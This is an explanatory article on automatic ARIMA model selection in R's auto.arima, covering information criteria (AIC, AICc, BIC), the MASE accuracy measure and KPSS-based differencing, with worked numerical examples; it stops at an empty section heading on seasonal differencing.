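# Automatic ARIMA: choosing a forecasting model by AIC with a limited search, and its use as a reference method

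## ARIMA models and the problem of choosing their order

Automatic ARIMA procedures choose a forecasting model for a series of numbers without a person's judgement. They choose among ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) models, which forecast a series from its own past values and the errors of past forecasts. George Box and Gwilym Jenkins set out the ARIMA approach in a 1970 book. The hard part has always been deciding how many past values and past errors to use for a given series. The best-known automatic procedure is auto.arima, a function in the statistical language R, which Hyndman and Khandakar (2008) described in *Automatic Time Series Forecasting*. It chooses using statistical tests and a score that balances fit against complexity, and it fits only a small share of the possible models. Researchers now routinely compare new forecasting methods, including large neural networks,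 with auto.arima.

A time series is a sequence of observations in time order, usually at equal intervals. The forecast horizon is the number of intervals ahead that a forecast reaches. To judge a method, forecasters hold back the end of the series as a test period, fit the model to everything before it, and compare the model's forecasts with the held-back data. *ARIMA models*, a chapter of the open OTexts textbook by Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, does this with monthly Australian sales of corticosteroid drugs, fitting on July 1991 to June 2006 and forecasting the next 24 months. The test period is needed because the size of a model's errors on the data it was fitted to is not a reliable guide to its errors on new data, as *Evaluating forecast accuracy* points out.

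### The parts of the model

The autoregressive part is a regression with the series' own past as the predictors. With p past values it reads

$$y_t = c + \phi_1 y_{t-1} + \dots + \phi_p y_{t-p} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $y_t$ is the value at time t, c is a constant, the $\phi$'s are coefficients that the software estimates from the data, and $\varepsilon_t$ is white noise: a random shock with mean zero and no correlation with the shocks before it. Take p = 1 and $\phi_1$ = 0.8. After a shock the series moves back towards its mean, closing a fifth of the remaining gap each period. A negative $\phi_1$ makes it swing from one side of the mean to the other. With one past value, $\phi_1$ has to lie between −1 and 1 if the series is to be stationary, which means that its statistical properties do not depend on when one looks at it.

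The moving average part uses past errors where the autoregressive part uses past values:

$$y_t = c + \varepsilon_t + \theta_1 \varepsilon_{t-1} + \dots + \theta_q \varepsilon_{t-q}$$

If q = 1 and $\theta_1$ = 0.5, half of last month's surprise carries over into this month and none into next month. The errors can't be observed directly, so the software has to reconstruct them while it estimates the coefficients. That makes ARIMA models harder to fit than ordinary regressions, and different programs give slightly different answers.

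Repeatedly substituting the one-term autoregression into itself (leaving out the constant), as OTexts does, turns it into an infinite moving average with shrinking weights: this period's shock, plus $\phi_1$ times the last one, plus $\phi_1^2$ times the one before that, and so on. Under a similar condition on the $\theta$'s, a moving average can also be rewritten as an infinite autoregression. Two models with quite different p and q can therefore describe the same series about equally well, which partly explains why it is hard to choose between them.

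Both parts assume a stationary series, and a series with a trend or a seasonal pattern is not stationary. The usual remedy is differencing, which replaces the series with its changes from one period to the next. Google's share price in 2015 wandered, but OTexts found that its daily changes looked just like white noise. The matching model, $y_t = y_{t-1} + \varepsilon_t$, is the random walk, and its forecast for every future day is the last observed price. The letter d stands for the number of times the series is differenced. Once is often enough, and more than twice is almost never necessary. "Integrated" in the model's name refers to reversing the differencing by adding the forecast changes back up into levels.

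What the constant c does depends on d, and the effect on long-range forecasts is large:

| Differences (d) | Long-range forecasts without a constant | Long-range forecasts with a constant |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | go to zero | go to the mean of the data |
| 1 | settle at a fixed level | follow a straight line (a drift) |
| 2 | follow a straight line | follow a quadratic curve |

The textbook advises against the last cell, and its software does not permit it.

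Seasonal data need the same machinery at a longer lag. Let m be the number of periods in a season's cycle, 12 for monthly data with a yearly pattern. A seasonal difference subtracts the value m periods earlier, and seasonal terms use the values and errors m, 2m or more periods back. To write everything in one line, statisticians use the backshift operator B, which moves a series back one period: $By_t = y_{t-1}$ and $B^{12}y_t = y_{t-12}$. A first difference is then $(1-B)y_t$. The full model, ARIMA(p,d,q)(P,D,Q)m, is

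$$\Phi(B^m)\,\phi(B)\,(1-B^m)^D(1-B)^d\,y_t = c + \Theta(B^m)\,\theta(B)\,\varepsilon_t$$

with these pieces:

- $\phi(B) = 1 - \phi_1 B - \dots - \phi_p B^p$ holds the p ordinary autoregressive terms, and $\theta(B) = 1 + \theta_1 B + \dots + \theta_q B^q$ the q ordinary moving average terms.
- $\Phi(B^m)$ and $\Theta(B^m)$ have the same form, but with P and Q terms at lags m, 2m and so on.
- $(1-B)^d$ takes d first differences and $(1-B^m)^D$ takes D seasonal ones.

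The six whole numbers p, d, q, P, D and Q are the order of the model. Petropoulos, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2022), in *Wielding Occam's razor*, give the example ARIMA(0,1,2)(1,1,0)12, a model for monthly data with one first difference, one seasonal difference, two past errors and one seasonal autoregressive term. Together, the two differences give $y_t - y_{t-1} - y_{t-12} + y_{t-13}$, this month's change minus the change in the same month a year ago. Multiplying the ordinary and seasonal parts also reduces the number of coefficients, so a model with one ordinary and one seasonal autoregressive term uses lags 1, 12 and 13 but has only two coefficients to estimate.

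### A forecast by hand

Suppose a firm sold 120 units last month and 128 this month, and that an ARIMA(1,1,0) without a constant, with $\phi_1$ = 0.5, describes its sales. In backshift form the model is $(1 - 0.5B)(1 - B)y_t = \varepsilon_t$. Multiplying out and moving everything but $y_t$ to the right gives

$$y_t = 1.5\,y_{t-1} - 0.5\,y_{t-2} + \varepsilon_t$$

The forecaster sets future errors to zero, their expected value. Next month's forecast is then 1.5 × 128 − 0.5 × 120 = 132. The forecast for the month after uses 132 in place of the unknown sales figure, which gives 1.5 × 132 − 0.5 × 128 = 134. Sales last rose by 8, and the forecast rises are 4, 2, 1 and so on, each half the one before, so the forecasts level off at 136. With a constant of 1 in the model, the first two forecasts are 133 and 136.5. The monthly rise then settles at 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 units, so the forecasts end up climbing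 along a straight line.

If the model had included moving average terms, the most recent residuals would have entered the sum in place of the past errors. The calculation is otherwise the same for longer models.

### Too few terms, too many terms

The forecast calculations assume that the model is known. Box and Jenkins make the same assumption in the chapter *Forecasting* of their book, where they remark that errors in estimating the coefficients will not seriously affect the forecasts unless there are few data. But the forecaster must choose the order first, and an order that is too low or too high makes the forecasts less accurate.

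A model with too few terms leaves out structure that could improve its forecasts. If the firm above had used a random walk, it would have forecast 128 units every month. If $\phi_1$ really was 0.5, that forecast would have been 4 units too low at the first step and 8 too low in the long run.

Suppose that the changes are white noise, so a random walk is the right model. An estimated coefficient will still not be exactly zero. The usual 95% limits for an autocorrelation that arises by chance are ±1.96/√T, where T is the number of observations. For fifty changes the limits are about ±0.28, so a correlation of 0.2 could easily be chance. A model with $\phi_1$ = 0.2 would then add 1.6 units to next month's forecast, although the true coefficient is zero. Every further term adds another chance of fitting noise, and the fit to past data doesn't reveal the problem. An extra coefficient can never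 worsen the best achievable fit, since the software could always set it to zero. Petropoulos and colleagues attribute the early disappointment with ARIMA to this overfitting. In the 1970s no other family of models fitted past data so well, yet in forecasting competitions ARIMA models, especially large ones, did worse on new data than their fit had suggested.

ARIMA prediction intervals, the ranges meant to contain the future value with a stated probability, tend to be too narrow, partly because the standard calculation ignores uncertainty about the model's order.

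### Reading the plots

Box and Jenkins relied on the analyst's trained eye and repeated trial and checking to choose the order, and "Box-Jenkins models" became another name for ARIMA models. The analyst plots the series, takes logarithms or a similar transformation if the swings grow with the level, and differences the series until it looks stationary. The analyst then examines two charts. The autocorrelation function (ACF) shows the correlation between the series and its own values k periods earlier, for each lag k. The partial autocorrelation function (PACF) shows the same correlation after removing the effect of the lags in between. For a pure autoregression of order p, the ACF dies away gradually and the PACF has its last significant spike at lag p. For a pure moving average of order q, the PACF dies away gradually and the ACF has its last significant spike at lag q. The analyst guesses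 an order, fits the model, looks for patterns in the residuals and adjusts the order. Nau's *Slides on ARIMA models* compares this process to turning three knobs on a box, p, d and q, until the residuals are white noise.

The ACF and PACF charts do not help in finding p or q when both are positive. For example, in Egypt's yearly exports as a share of GDP from 1960 to 2017, the ACF decays in waves and the last significant PACF spike is at lag 4, which the textbook rule reads as ARIMA(4,0,0). The automatic procedure chose ARIMA(2,0,1), which no simple reading of the charts would suggest. This model has one coefficient fewer and a slightly lower AICc (294.3 against 294.7). AICc measures fit with a penalty for each coefficient, and lower values are better.

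Choosing the order from charts worked less well for the corticosteroid series. OTexts used the charts to choose ARIMA(3,0,0)(2,1,0)12, which had the highest root mean squared error (0.0668) of the sixteen models compared over the 24-month test period. OTexts also tried variations on this model, and the one with the lowest AICc, ARIMA(3,0,1)(0,1,2)12, had the second-lowest error, 0.0621. The automatic procedure at its default settings chose a model with an error of 0.0630, within 2% of the best (0.0619). This is a single series, and the errors of the sixteen models span only about 8%, but the improvement came from fitting alternatives and scoring them, which a computer can do.

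Choosing the order also required skill. Hyndman and Khandakar note that people usually consider order selection subjective and difficult to apply, and that firms commonly have more than a thousand product lines to forecast at least monthly, often with nobody trained to do it. At ten minutes a series, a thousand series would take one analyst about 167 hours, or roughly a month, by which time the next forecasts would be due. Large retailers have far more series to forecast. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that Walmart has about 200,000 products in more than 10,000 stores, or 2 billion combinations.

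### Automatic procedures before 2008

Statisticians had been trying to automate the choice of order since the early 1980s. Computing time was the obstacle, because each candidate order with moving average terms needs its own slow search for the best coefficients. In 1982, Hannan and Rissanen reduced it by first fitting one long autoregression, which is quick, and using its residuals as estimates of the unobservable errors. Each candidate model then becomes a standard regression, so a computer can fit many of them quickly. Their method covered stationary series without seasonality. Gómez extended it to seasonal models in 1998, and in the same year he and Maravall built it into the programs TRAMO and SEATS, which look for the model with the lowest BIC, a score like AICc that penalizes extra parameters more heavily on long series. Liu's 1989 method, used in the SCA-Expert software, relied on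 filtering and rules of thumb instead.

Commercial products such as Forecast Pro and its rival Autobox also chose ARIMA models automatically. Forecast Pro was well known for its algorithm, which took part in the M3 competition, a forecasting contest on 3,003 series whose results appeared in 2000. Hyndman and Khandakar, who review these products, note that the public literature does not document the commercial algorithms, so outsiders could not check how the programs produced their forecasts. They published a full description and free code for their own algorithm.

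### Scoring forecasts: seasonal naive and MASE

When no analyst examines each series, a method is judged by its average score over many series, so the scores need a common scale. The simplest reference for this scale is the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same point in the last season. For monthly data, the forecast for next January is last January's value. This is the forecast from a seasonal random walk, ARIMA(0,0,0)(0,1,0)m without a constant, which is a candidate in every ARIMA procedure that allows a seasonal difference. For data without seasons, m is 1 and the forecast is the last value.

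Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error, MASE, after showing how the usual measures break down. Percentage errors involve dividing by the actual value, which is impossible when a month's sales are zero. Of the measures they compared on three real series, among them Disney's monthly stock returns and the sales of a lubricant, only MASE gave usable numbers throughout. In its seasonal form it is

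$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{mean absolute error over the test period}}{\frac{1}{T-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}|y_t - y_{t-m}|}$$

where T is now the number of observations before the test period. The denominator is the average error that the seasonal naive forecast makes on those earlier data.

Suppose quarterly sales were 10, 20, 30 and 40 in one year and 12, 23, 31 and 42 in the next. The absolute errors of the seasonal naive method are then 2, 3, 1 and 2, with a mean of 2. If another method forecasts 13, 25, 33 and 43 for the third year and actual sales are 14, 26, 33 and 45, its mean absolute error is 1 and its MASE is 1/2 = 0.5.

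The seasonal naive forecast for that third year would have missed by 2.5 on average, a MASE of 1.25. A MASE above 1 means that a method's errors were larger on average than the naive errors on the earlier data. The method may still have been more accurate than the seasonal naive forecast over the test period, and checking this requires both scores. A series that barely moved before the test period has a tiny denominator, so its MASE can dominate an average over many series.

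An automatically chosen ARIMA model fitted to Australia's quarterly cement production for 1988–2007 had a MASE of 0.55 on those years and 1.27 over the next ten quarters.

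## AIC, AICc and BIC: scoring fit against complexity

The cement model's scaled error was more than twice as large on new quarters as on the years used to estimate its coefficients. An information criterion is meant to allow for that gap without holding back any data. It adds a penalty for each estimated parameter to a measure of how poorly the model fits past data, and the model with the lowest total is preferred. AIC, AICc and BIC all base their measure of fit on the likelihood but use different penalties.

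### The likelihood of a fitted model

An ARIMA model gives a range of possible values for the next period as well as a single forecast. The software assumes normal errors, so these values follow a bell curve centred on the forecast. If the errors of the firm with a forecast of 132 units have a standard deviation of 4, the height of the curve is 0.100 at 132 units, 0.060 at 136 and 0.013 at 140. The height at the actual value shows how probable that outcome was under the model.

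Multiplying these heights over every period gives the likelihood, L, which is the probability density of the whole observed series under the model. Maximum likelihood estimation searches for the coefficients that maximize L. For ARIMA models, this gives results very similar to minimizing the sum of squared errors, according to the textbook section *Estimation and order selection*.

A product of many small numbers is awkward to handle, so programs report its natural logarithm, log L. In the firm's case a miss of one standard deviation lowers log L by 0.5, and a miss of two lowers it by 2. A wider curve would soften the big misses, but it would also be lower in the middle, so a vague model gains nothing overall. Once the software has found the best coefficients, −2 log L is roughly

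$$T \log \hat\sigma^2 + \text{constant}$$

where T is the number of observations left after differencing and $\hat\sigma^2$ is the average squared one-step error. The exact expression in Purdue University's *Model Estimation and Model Checking Tools* has one more term, which depends on the coefficients and is usually small. A better fit means a smaller $\hat\sigma^2$ and so a lower −2 log L.

### The three formulas

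Let K be the number of estimated parameters. For a seasonal ARIMA model this is p + q + P + Q, plus 1 if the model has a constant, plus 1 for the error variance. Then

$$\text{AIC} = -2\log L + 2K$$

$$\text{AICc} = \text{AIC} + \frac{2K(K+1)}{T-K-1}$$

$$\text{BIC} = -2\log L + K\log T$$

Programs differ in which parameters they count. The AIC formula that Hyndman and Khandakar published doesn't count the error variance as a parameter, but their software does. The formula in *Automatic ARIMA selection*, IMSL's manual for another automatic tool, uses p + q + 1 parameters. Counting one more parameter for every model raises every AIC by 2 without changing the ranking, but it means that scores from different programs aren't directly comparable. In *AIC calculations*, Hyndman (2023) explains why two R functions for linear regression return different AICs.

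### A worked example: US electricity generation

Hyndman and Khandakar applied auto.arima to annual US net electricity generation for 1949–2003, a series of 55 values in billions of kilowatt-hours. It chose ARIMA(2,1,2) with drift, which has a log likelihood of −283.34. Differencing the series once leaves T = 54 observations. The model's parameters are two autoregressive coefficients, two moving average coefficients, the drift and the error variance, so K = 6.

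- −2 log L = 566.68
- AIC = 566.68 + 2 × 6 = 578.68
- AICc = 578.68 + (2 × 6 × 7)/(54 − 6 − 1) = 578.68 + 1.79 = 580.47
- BIC = 566.68 + 6 × log 54 = 566.68 + 23.93 = 590.61

The published scores are 578.67 for AIC, 580.46 for AICc and 590.61 for BIC. The differences of 0.01 come from rounding the log likelihood. The match also confirms the counting rules, because AIC would be 576.68 if the error variance were not counted as a parameter, and BIC would be 590.72 if T were 55.

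Only the differences between models' scores matter, not the size of any one score. If the data were in millions of kilowatt-hours, every candidate's score would rise by the same large amount. Scores can also be negative. In Hyndman's course slides *Transformations for variance stabilization*, a model for the logarithm of monthly debit card spending in Iceland has an AIC of −466.7. Scores are comparable only when the models describe the same data, so they can't be used to choose between models with different orders of differencing.

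For the electricity series, a competing model with one extra coefficient would need a log likelihood above −282.34 to score better on AIC, above −282.02 on AICc and above −281.35 on BIC. The extra coefficient would have to cut the average squared error by about 3.6%, 4.8% and 7.1% respectively.

These hurdles depend on the length of the series. The total penalty for a model with six parameters is:

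| Observations (T) | AIC | AICc | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12 | 21.3 | 16.6 |
| 26 | 12 | 16.4 | 19.5 |
| 54 | 12 | 13.8 | 23.9 |
| 200 | 12 | 12.4 | 31.8 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 12.1 | 41.4 |

As the number of observations grows, the BIC penalty increases and the AICc penalty shrinks towards that of AIC. For a model of this size, AICc is stricter than BIC up to 20 observations, although people often call BIC the strictest of the three.

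### Where the penalties come from

Akaike's idea was to ask how well the fitted model would describe new data from the same source. The Kullback-Leibler distance measures how far a model's probability distribution f is from the true distribution g:

$$\int g \log\frac{g}{f} = \int g\log g - \int g\log f$$

The first integral on the right doesn't involve the model, so it doesn't affect comparisons between candidates. The remaining term, the cross entropy, is the average of −log f over data from the true process. The lecture notes *AIC and Cross Entropy* use it to justify the AIC formula. AIC estimates twice the cross entropy for a new series of the same length, so the model with the lowest AIC seems closest to the true process.

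The true process is unknown, so the forecaster can only compute −2 log L on the data used to fit the model. Because the software chose the coefficients to fit those data, this value tends to be lower than it would be on new data. Pollock's *The AIC Criterion* derives the correction by imagining a second, independent sample from the same process, with the model fitted to one sample and scored on the other.

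A simple model shows where the 2 in AIC's penalty comes from. Suppose a series of T observations is a constant mean plus white noise with a known variance of 1. Apart from a constant, −2 log L is then the sum of squared errors. This sum averages T around the true mean but T − 1 around the sample mean, which is the value that minimizes it. On a new sample of the same length, the old sample mean has an error of its own with variance 1/T. This adds 1/T on average to each of the T squared errors, so their sum averages T + 1. The gap between T − 1 and T + 1 is 2, for one estimated parameter. Half of it comes from fitting the mean to the old data, and half from the error the estimated mean adds to forecasts of new data. In long series, each further parameter adds about 2 more, provided the candidate model is close to the truth.

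The gap is wider in short series because the software also has to estimate the error variance. This estimate tends to be too low, so new errors look larger relative to it. For an ordinary regression with normal errors, the gap is exactly 2KT/(T − K − 1), which equals the AICc penalty. The formula is approximate for ARIMA models because they use the series' own past as predictors.

BIC approximates the probability of the data under a model, averaged over all the coefficient values the model allows rather than evaluated at the best-fitting ones. Each estimate is accurate to roughly 1/√T, so the share of a coefficient's range that fits the data well shrinks at the same rate. On the −2 log scale, this adds a penalty of log T per parameter.

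All three scores assume that the software has maximized the likelihood. *Facts and fallacies of the AIC* (2013), a post on Rob Hyndman's blog Hyndsight, lists this first among the points that users misunderstand. To save time, however, auto.arima ranks candidates by approximate scores when a series has more than 150 observations or a season longer than 12 periods, and uses full maximum likelihood only for the final model.

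### Efficiency and consistency

Most of the theory concerns what happens as a series gets longer and longer. It starts from the view that a real series probably depends on its whole past, with weights that fade but never reach zero. Any autoregression with p past values is then an approximation. Its squared one-step forecast error exceeds the unavoidable noise variance σ² by about

$$\frac{p\,\sigma^2}{T} + b(p)$$

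where the first term is the cost of estimating p coefficients and b(p) is the cost of ignoring everything further back. An order selection method is asymptotically efficient if, in the long run, its excess error is no larger than that of the best candidate.

A result in Ing (2007), *Accumulated Prediction Errors, Information Criteria and Optimal Forecasting for Autoregressive Time Series*, helps explain why a penalty of 2 does well here. With a penalty of c per parameter, the selected order ends up close to the one that minimizes (c − 1)pσ²/T + b(p). At c = 2 this equals the extra forecast error from estimating p coefficients and omitting longer lags. One unit of the penalty offsets the improvement in fit that comes from estimating the coefficients on the same data, and the other accounts for estimation error. BIC has c = log T, which penalizes parameters too heavily, and Ing shows that BIC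 is not efficient even when the weights on the past fade exponentially, as they do in any ARMA model with a moving average term.

For example, suppose that a series of 200 observations is a moving average with $\theta_1$ = 0.8 and that the forecaster approximates it with an autoregression. By the formulas above, the best choice is seven past values, which gives an excess error of 4.5% of σ². BIC's target order is four, which gives 6.3%. The excess error is nearly 40% larger with four values than with seven, but the total squared error is only 1.7% larger, because most of it is noise that no model can remove.

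Shibata proved the original efficiency result in 1980, assuming normal noise, an infinite true order, and a largest candidate order that grows more slowly than √T. He also assumed that the forecaster fits the model to one series and forecasts an independent copy of it, whereas in practice forecasters predict the same series they fitted. Ing and Wei (2005), in *Order Selection for Same-Realization Predictions in Autoregressive Processes*, were the first to prove that AIC is efficient for forecasting the same series. The distinction can matter, because for a random walk the excess error from estimating a one-term autoregression is only about 15% as large on the same series as on an independent copy. Ing and Wei did not need normal noise, but they kept the infinite order and required independent shocks with finite moments of every order. They also added a technical condition on how quickly the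 excess error rises away from the best order. In their simulations, AIC gave satisfactory forecasts for series of finite length.

Independent shocks are an awkward assumption for data such as share prices, which have calm and volatile spells. Jirak and Köstenberger (2024), in *Sharp oracle inequalities and universality of the AIC and FPE*, replaced it with a much weaker one, that the dependence between observations fades fast enough as they get further apart. Their result covers GARCH models, the standard description of such volatility. However, it again concerns forecasts of an independent copy of the series, as Shibata's did, and it still rules out a finite true order.

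If the true order is finite, BIC has the advantage because it is consistent. As the series grows, the probability that it selects the smallest true model approaches 1, as long as that model is among the candidates. An unnecessary coefficient improves −2 log L by a random amount that doesn't grow with T, so BIC's penalty of log T eventually outweighs the improvement, whereas AIC's fixed penalty always leaves some chance of adding the coefficient. Omitting a coefficient that belongs in the model worsens the fit more and more as T grows, so both criteria eventually include it. Jirak and Köstenberger note that BIC is optimal in this case and AIC is not.

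The textbook section *Selecting predictors* argues that there is rarely a true model, and that even if there were one, finding it would not guarantee the best forecasts, because the estimated coefficients may be inaccurate. For example, suppose the true model is an autoregression with $\phi_1$ = 0.1 and the forecaster has 50 observations. Leaving the coefficient out adds about 1% of σ² to the expected squared error, while estimating it adds about 2%, so the wrong model forecasts better.

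The Hannan-Quinn criterion is a compromise between AIC and BIC. Its penalty per parameter is c log(log T), with c just above 2, or about 3.3 at 200 observations, compared with 2 for AIC and 5.3 for BIC. It is consistent when the true order is finite, and Ing found it efficient when the weights fade exponentially. For weights that fade more slowly, he proposed a two-stage hybrid of AIC and a BIC-like criterion. auto.arima offers neither Hannan-Quinn nor the hybrid.

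The theorems don't quite describe auto.arima, because they concern stationary series and pure autoregressions whose maximum order grows with the data, whereas auto.arima works on differenced data, allows moving average terms and by default stops at five non-seasonal terms of each kind. Allowing moving averages also changes the argument above, because the series in the 200-observation example then has a finite order, q = 1. The theory favours AIC for forecasting when every candidate is an approximation, but it doesn't establish that AIC will forecast better than BIC on fifty or a hundred observations of a particular series.

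### Holding data back instead

A forecaster can also choose the candidate with the smallest error over a test period. SAS's *Using information criteria to select forecasting model (Part 2)* (2016) gives the example of holding out the last 12 months of a four-year sales history. Hyndman and Khandakar object that there are often too few held-out errors for a reliable choice, and conclude that a penalized measure of fit is usually better. In the SAS example, the choice rests on only 12 errors, all from one year, and the models are fitted to only three years of data.

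Cross-validation for time series uses the data more fully. The forecaster fits the model to an early stretch, forecasts the next value, adds the observed value to the data, refits, and repeats this to the end of the series. Ing found that, for autoregressions fitted to long series, this procedure behaves like an information criterion whose penalty depends on where the forecasts begin. If they begin after a fraction δ of the series, the implied penalty per parameter is about 1 + log(1/δ)/(1 − δ).

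| Forecasts begin after | Implied penalty per parameter |
|---|---|
| 10% of the series | 3.56 |
| 50% | 2.39 |
| 75% | 2.15 |
| 90% | 2.05 |

Starting cross-validation early in the series penalizes large models more, because their coefficients are estimated from very few observations. Starting late gives nearly the same penalty as AIC but leaves few forecast errors to average. Choosing where to start therefore also means choosing a penalty.

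It is also slow. For the electricity series, starting halfway would mean 27 fits per candidate instead of one. auto.arima may try up to 94 candidates, so a single short series could need more than 2,500 fits.

Within one family of models, an information criterion is the better tool, especially when the series are short or number in the thousands. The likelihood also depends on the whole bell curve, so it can distinguish two models with the same point forecasts but different prediction intervals. Hyndman and Khandakar use AIC this way for exponential smoothing, a family of methods that forecast from weighted averages of past data.

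Held-out errors are necessary when the candidates' likelihoods aren't comparable. OTexts' *ARIMA vs ETS* warns against using AICc to compare ARIMA with exponential smoothing models, because the software calculates their likelihoods differently. Such a comparison would be misleading for the electricity series, where the exponential smoothing model has an AIC of 634.04 and the ARIMA model 578.67, yet Hyndman and Khandakar describe the two models' errors on the fitted data as very similar. Held-out errors are also needed to compare neural networks, many of which have no likelihood. Cross-validation also makes sense for a forecaster who cares about one distant horizon, such as twelve months ahead, because the criteria score one-step forecasts. The series must be long enough to supply a good number of errors at that horizon.

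### Why auto.arima uses AICc

The forecast package has used AICc by default for more than a decade, but most people still summarize the method as selection by AIC. Hyndman and Khandakar's 2008 paper describes it that way, as does the updated version written for version 8.23 of the package. The default changed to AICc in version 3.17, according to the change log in CRAN's *forecast 9.0.2*. Hyndsight's *forecast package v4.0* (2012) announced the change to users that December, described AICc as the bias-corrected form of AIC, and said the change might affect very short series.

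Brockwell and Davis (1991), in *Model Building and Forecasting with ARIMA Processes*, had already made AICc their main criterion for choosing p and q. In *AICc vs AIC for model selection*, a 2006 exchange on an R mailing list, a user with 26 observations of demand data asked whether the package should use AICc. Graves thought that a single series of that length could hardly justify anything beyond a one-term autoregression.

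Short series are common in business, and differencing makes them shorter. Three years of monthly sales are 36 values, and one seasonal difference leaves 24. The current code, *R/newarima2.R*, would still allow a model with 14 parameters for such a series: five ordinary and one seasonal autoregressive term, the same number of moving-average terms, a drift and the error variance. The penalty for that model is 28 under AIC, 44.5 under BIC and 74.7 under AICc. With AIC, an automatic search through many candidates could easily choose a model that fits the noise.

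On longer series, AICc differs little from AIC. For the Icelandic model, which has six parameters and about 150 observations, AICc is only 0.6 higher. Because AICc also protects against overfitting on short series, it is a suitable default for a function that has to run unattended on both. Users can still choose AIC or BIC through the `ic` argument. The code goes back to AIC by itself only when a series has three values or fewer. With three values, even a model with just a mean and a variance would make the AICc formula divide by zero.

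## Choosing how many times to difference

auto.arima has to fix d and D before it compares any scores, because differencing changes the data that the likelihood describes. For the US electricity series, a model with d = 0 describes 55 values and a model with d = 1 describes 54 changes. In the ARIMA(2,1,2) model, each change contributes about 10.5 to −2 log L, so losing one observation shifts the score by much more than the 2 points that AIC adds for a parameter. The comparison also depends on the unit of measurement. Restating the series in millions of kilowatt-hours instead of billions adds 2 log 1000 = 13.8 to −2 log L for every observation, so the score of the model with d = 0, which has one more observation, rises by 13.8 more than the score of the model with d = 1.

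Choosing d and D by AIC is difficult because, as Hyndman and Khandakar explain, a model with differencing has no likelihood for the original series. A random walk, for example, specifies the changes but not where the series started. R's basic `arima` function obtains a likelihood by using a diffuse prior, which treats the values before the start of the series as random, with mean zero and a very large variance. A forecaster could then choose d and D by the lowest AIC, but Hyndman and Khandakar rejected this method because it tends to difference too often, which they say makes forecasts worse and prediction intervals wider.

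### What an unnecessary difference costs

Suppose a series is a one-term autoregression around a fixed mean, and the forecaster differences it anyway and uses a random walk. If the forecaster would otherwise have known the mean and $\phi_1$, the expected squared error h periods ahead grows by the factor

$$\frac{2}{1+\phi_1^h}$$

With $\phi_1$ = 0.95, the mean squared forecast error increases by 2.6% for the next period, 30% at twelve periods and 84% at 48. The stated prediction interval is about 30% too wide at twelve periods and more than twice as wide as it should be at 48, because a random walk's uncertainty grows without limit while the true series stays near its mean. Unnecessary differencing therefore does little harm to one-step forecasts of a slow-moving series. In practice it can even improve them, because without differencing the forecaster has to estimate the mean and $\phi_1$.

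A moving average coefficient of −1 would cancel the unnecessary difference exactly, but auto.arima rejects models with a coefficient at or near −1. Hyndman and Khandakar cite Smith and Yadav (1994) to support the claim that unnecessary differencing harms forecasts. That paper examined a related error, taking a full difference of a series that needs only a fractional one.

### The KPSS test

A series that needs a first difference has a unit root. In the one-term autoregression this means $\phi_1$ = 1, so the effect of a shock never fades. The null hypothesis of the KPSS test, named after Kwiatkowski, Phillips, Schmidt and Shin, is that the series is stationary, and the test rejects this assumption only if the data give strong evidence against it.

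The test uses the fact that a stationary series keeps crossing its mean, while a series with a unit root can stay on one side for a long time. Let $e_t$ be the deviation of $y_t$ from the average of the whole series, and let $S_t = e_1 + \dots + e_t$ be the running total of the deviations. The statistic is

$$\text{KPSS} = \frac{\frac{1}{T^2}\sum_{t=1}^{T} S_t^2}{\hat\lambda^2}, \qquad \hat\lambda^2 = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} e_t^2 + \frac{2}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{l}\left(1-\frac{i}{l+1}\right)\sum_{t=i+1}^{T} e_t e_{t-i}$$

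The denominator is a variance corrected for autocorrelation up to lag l. The package's code for these tests, *R/unitRoot.R* (Hyndman, Razbash and O'Hara-Wild), sets l to the whole part of 3√T/13, which is 2 for a hundred observations. Values of the test statistic above 0.463 are significant at the 5% level.

Take the eight values 10, 12, 11, 13, 15, 16, 18 and 17, with mean 14. (Eight is too few for a serious test, but it keeps the sums short, and l is 0.)

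- The deviations are −4, −2, −3, −1, 1, 2, 4 and 3, and their running totals are −4, −6, −9, −10, −9, −7, −3 and 0.
- The squared totals sum to 372, and 372/64 = 5.81. The variance is 60/8 = 7.5, so the statistic is 0.775. This is significant, so the series needs a difference.
- The changes are 2, −1, 2, 2, 1, 2 and −1. The same calculation gives 0.095, which is not significant, so the procedure stops at d = 1.

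The statistic depends on the order of the values as well as their spread. The same eight numbers give 0.06 when rearranged as 10, 18, 11, 17, 12, 16, 13, 15.

auto.arima repeats this cycle of testing and differencing until a result is insignificant, or until d reaches 2. By default the test allows for a constant mean but not for a trend. A series that fluctuates around a straight line will therefore usually fail it too, and auto.arima will difference the series and consider a drift, even though a fitted line would have been enough to make it stationary.

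### Why the null hypothesis matters

The older Dickey-Fuller tests instead take a unit root as the null, so a forecaster who relies on them differences the data unless there is strong evidence against doing so. Kwiatkowski, Phillips and Schmidt (1990), in *Testing the Null Hypothesis of Stationarity Against the Alternative of Unit Root*, pointed out that these tests may often fail to reject a unit root only because most economic series carry little information on the question. On a short, noisy series, a Dickey-Fuller test will often lead to d = 1 and the KPSS test to d = 0, because the data give too little evidence to reject either null. Hyndman and Khandakar chose KPSS because they wanted fewer differences.

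The KPSS test can reject stationarity far too often when a series is stationary but strongly autocorrelated. *Size Distortions of Tests of the Null Hypothesis of Stationarity* (Caner and Kilian, 2000) reports simulations of stationary one-term autoregressions with coefficients up to 0.99 and samples of 100, 300 and 600 observations. A 5% test should reject stationarity in 5% of such trials, but KPSS rejected it in up to 77%. Economists commonly expect deviations in real exchange rates (exchange rates adjusted for price levels) to halve in three to five years. For these series, Caner and Kilian estimated a false rejection rate of about 60% on monthly data and 30% on quarterly data. Raising the critical value to suit such series removes the excess false rejections, but the test then detects a true unit root as rarely as 20% of the time.

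auto.arima's version is probably worse in this respect. Caner and Kilian used 12 lags in the denominator for 100 observations, against the package's 2. If $\phi_1$ = 0.9, a two-lag correction captures only about a seventh of the long-run variance that it is meant to estimate, and a twelve-lag correction nearly half. A denominator that is too small makes the statistic too large.

These false rejections occur mainly when $\phi_1$ is close to 1, where an extra difference does the least harm to short-horizon forecasts. They matter more when forecasting several years of monthly data. Testing still seems better than a blanket rule. *Unit Root Tests Are Useful for Selecting Forecasting Models* compared always differencing, never differencing and testing first on one-term autoregressions with a trend. Testing first routinely gave more accurate forecasts than always differencing.

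### The seasonal difference

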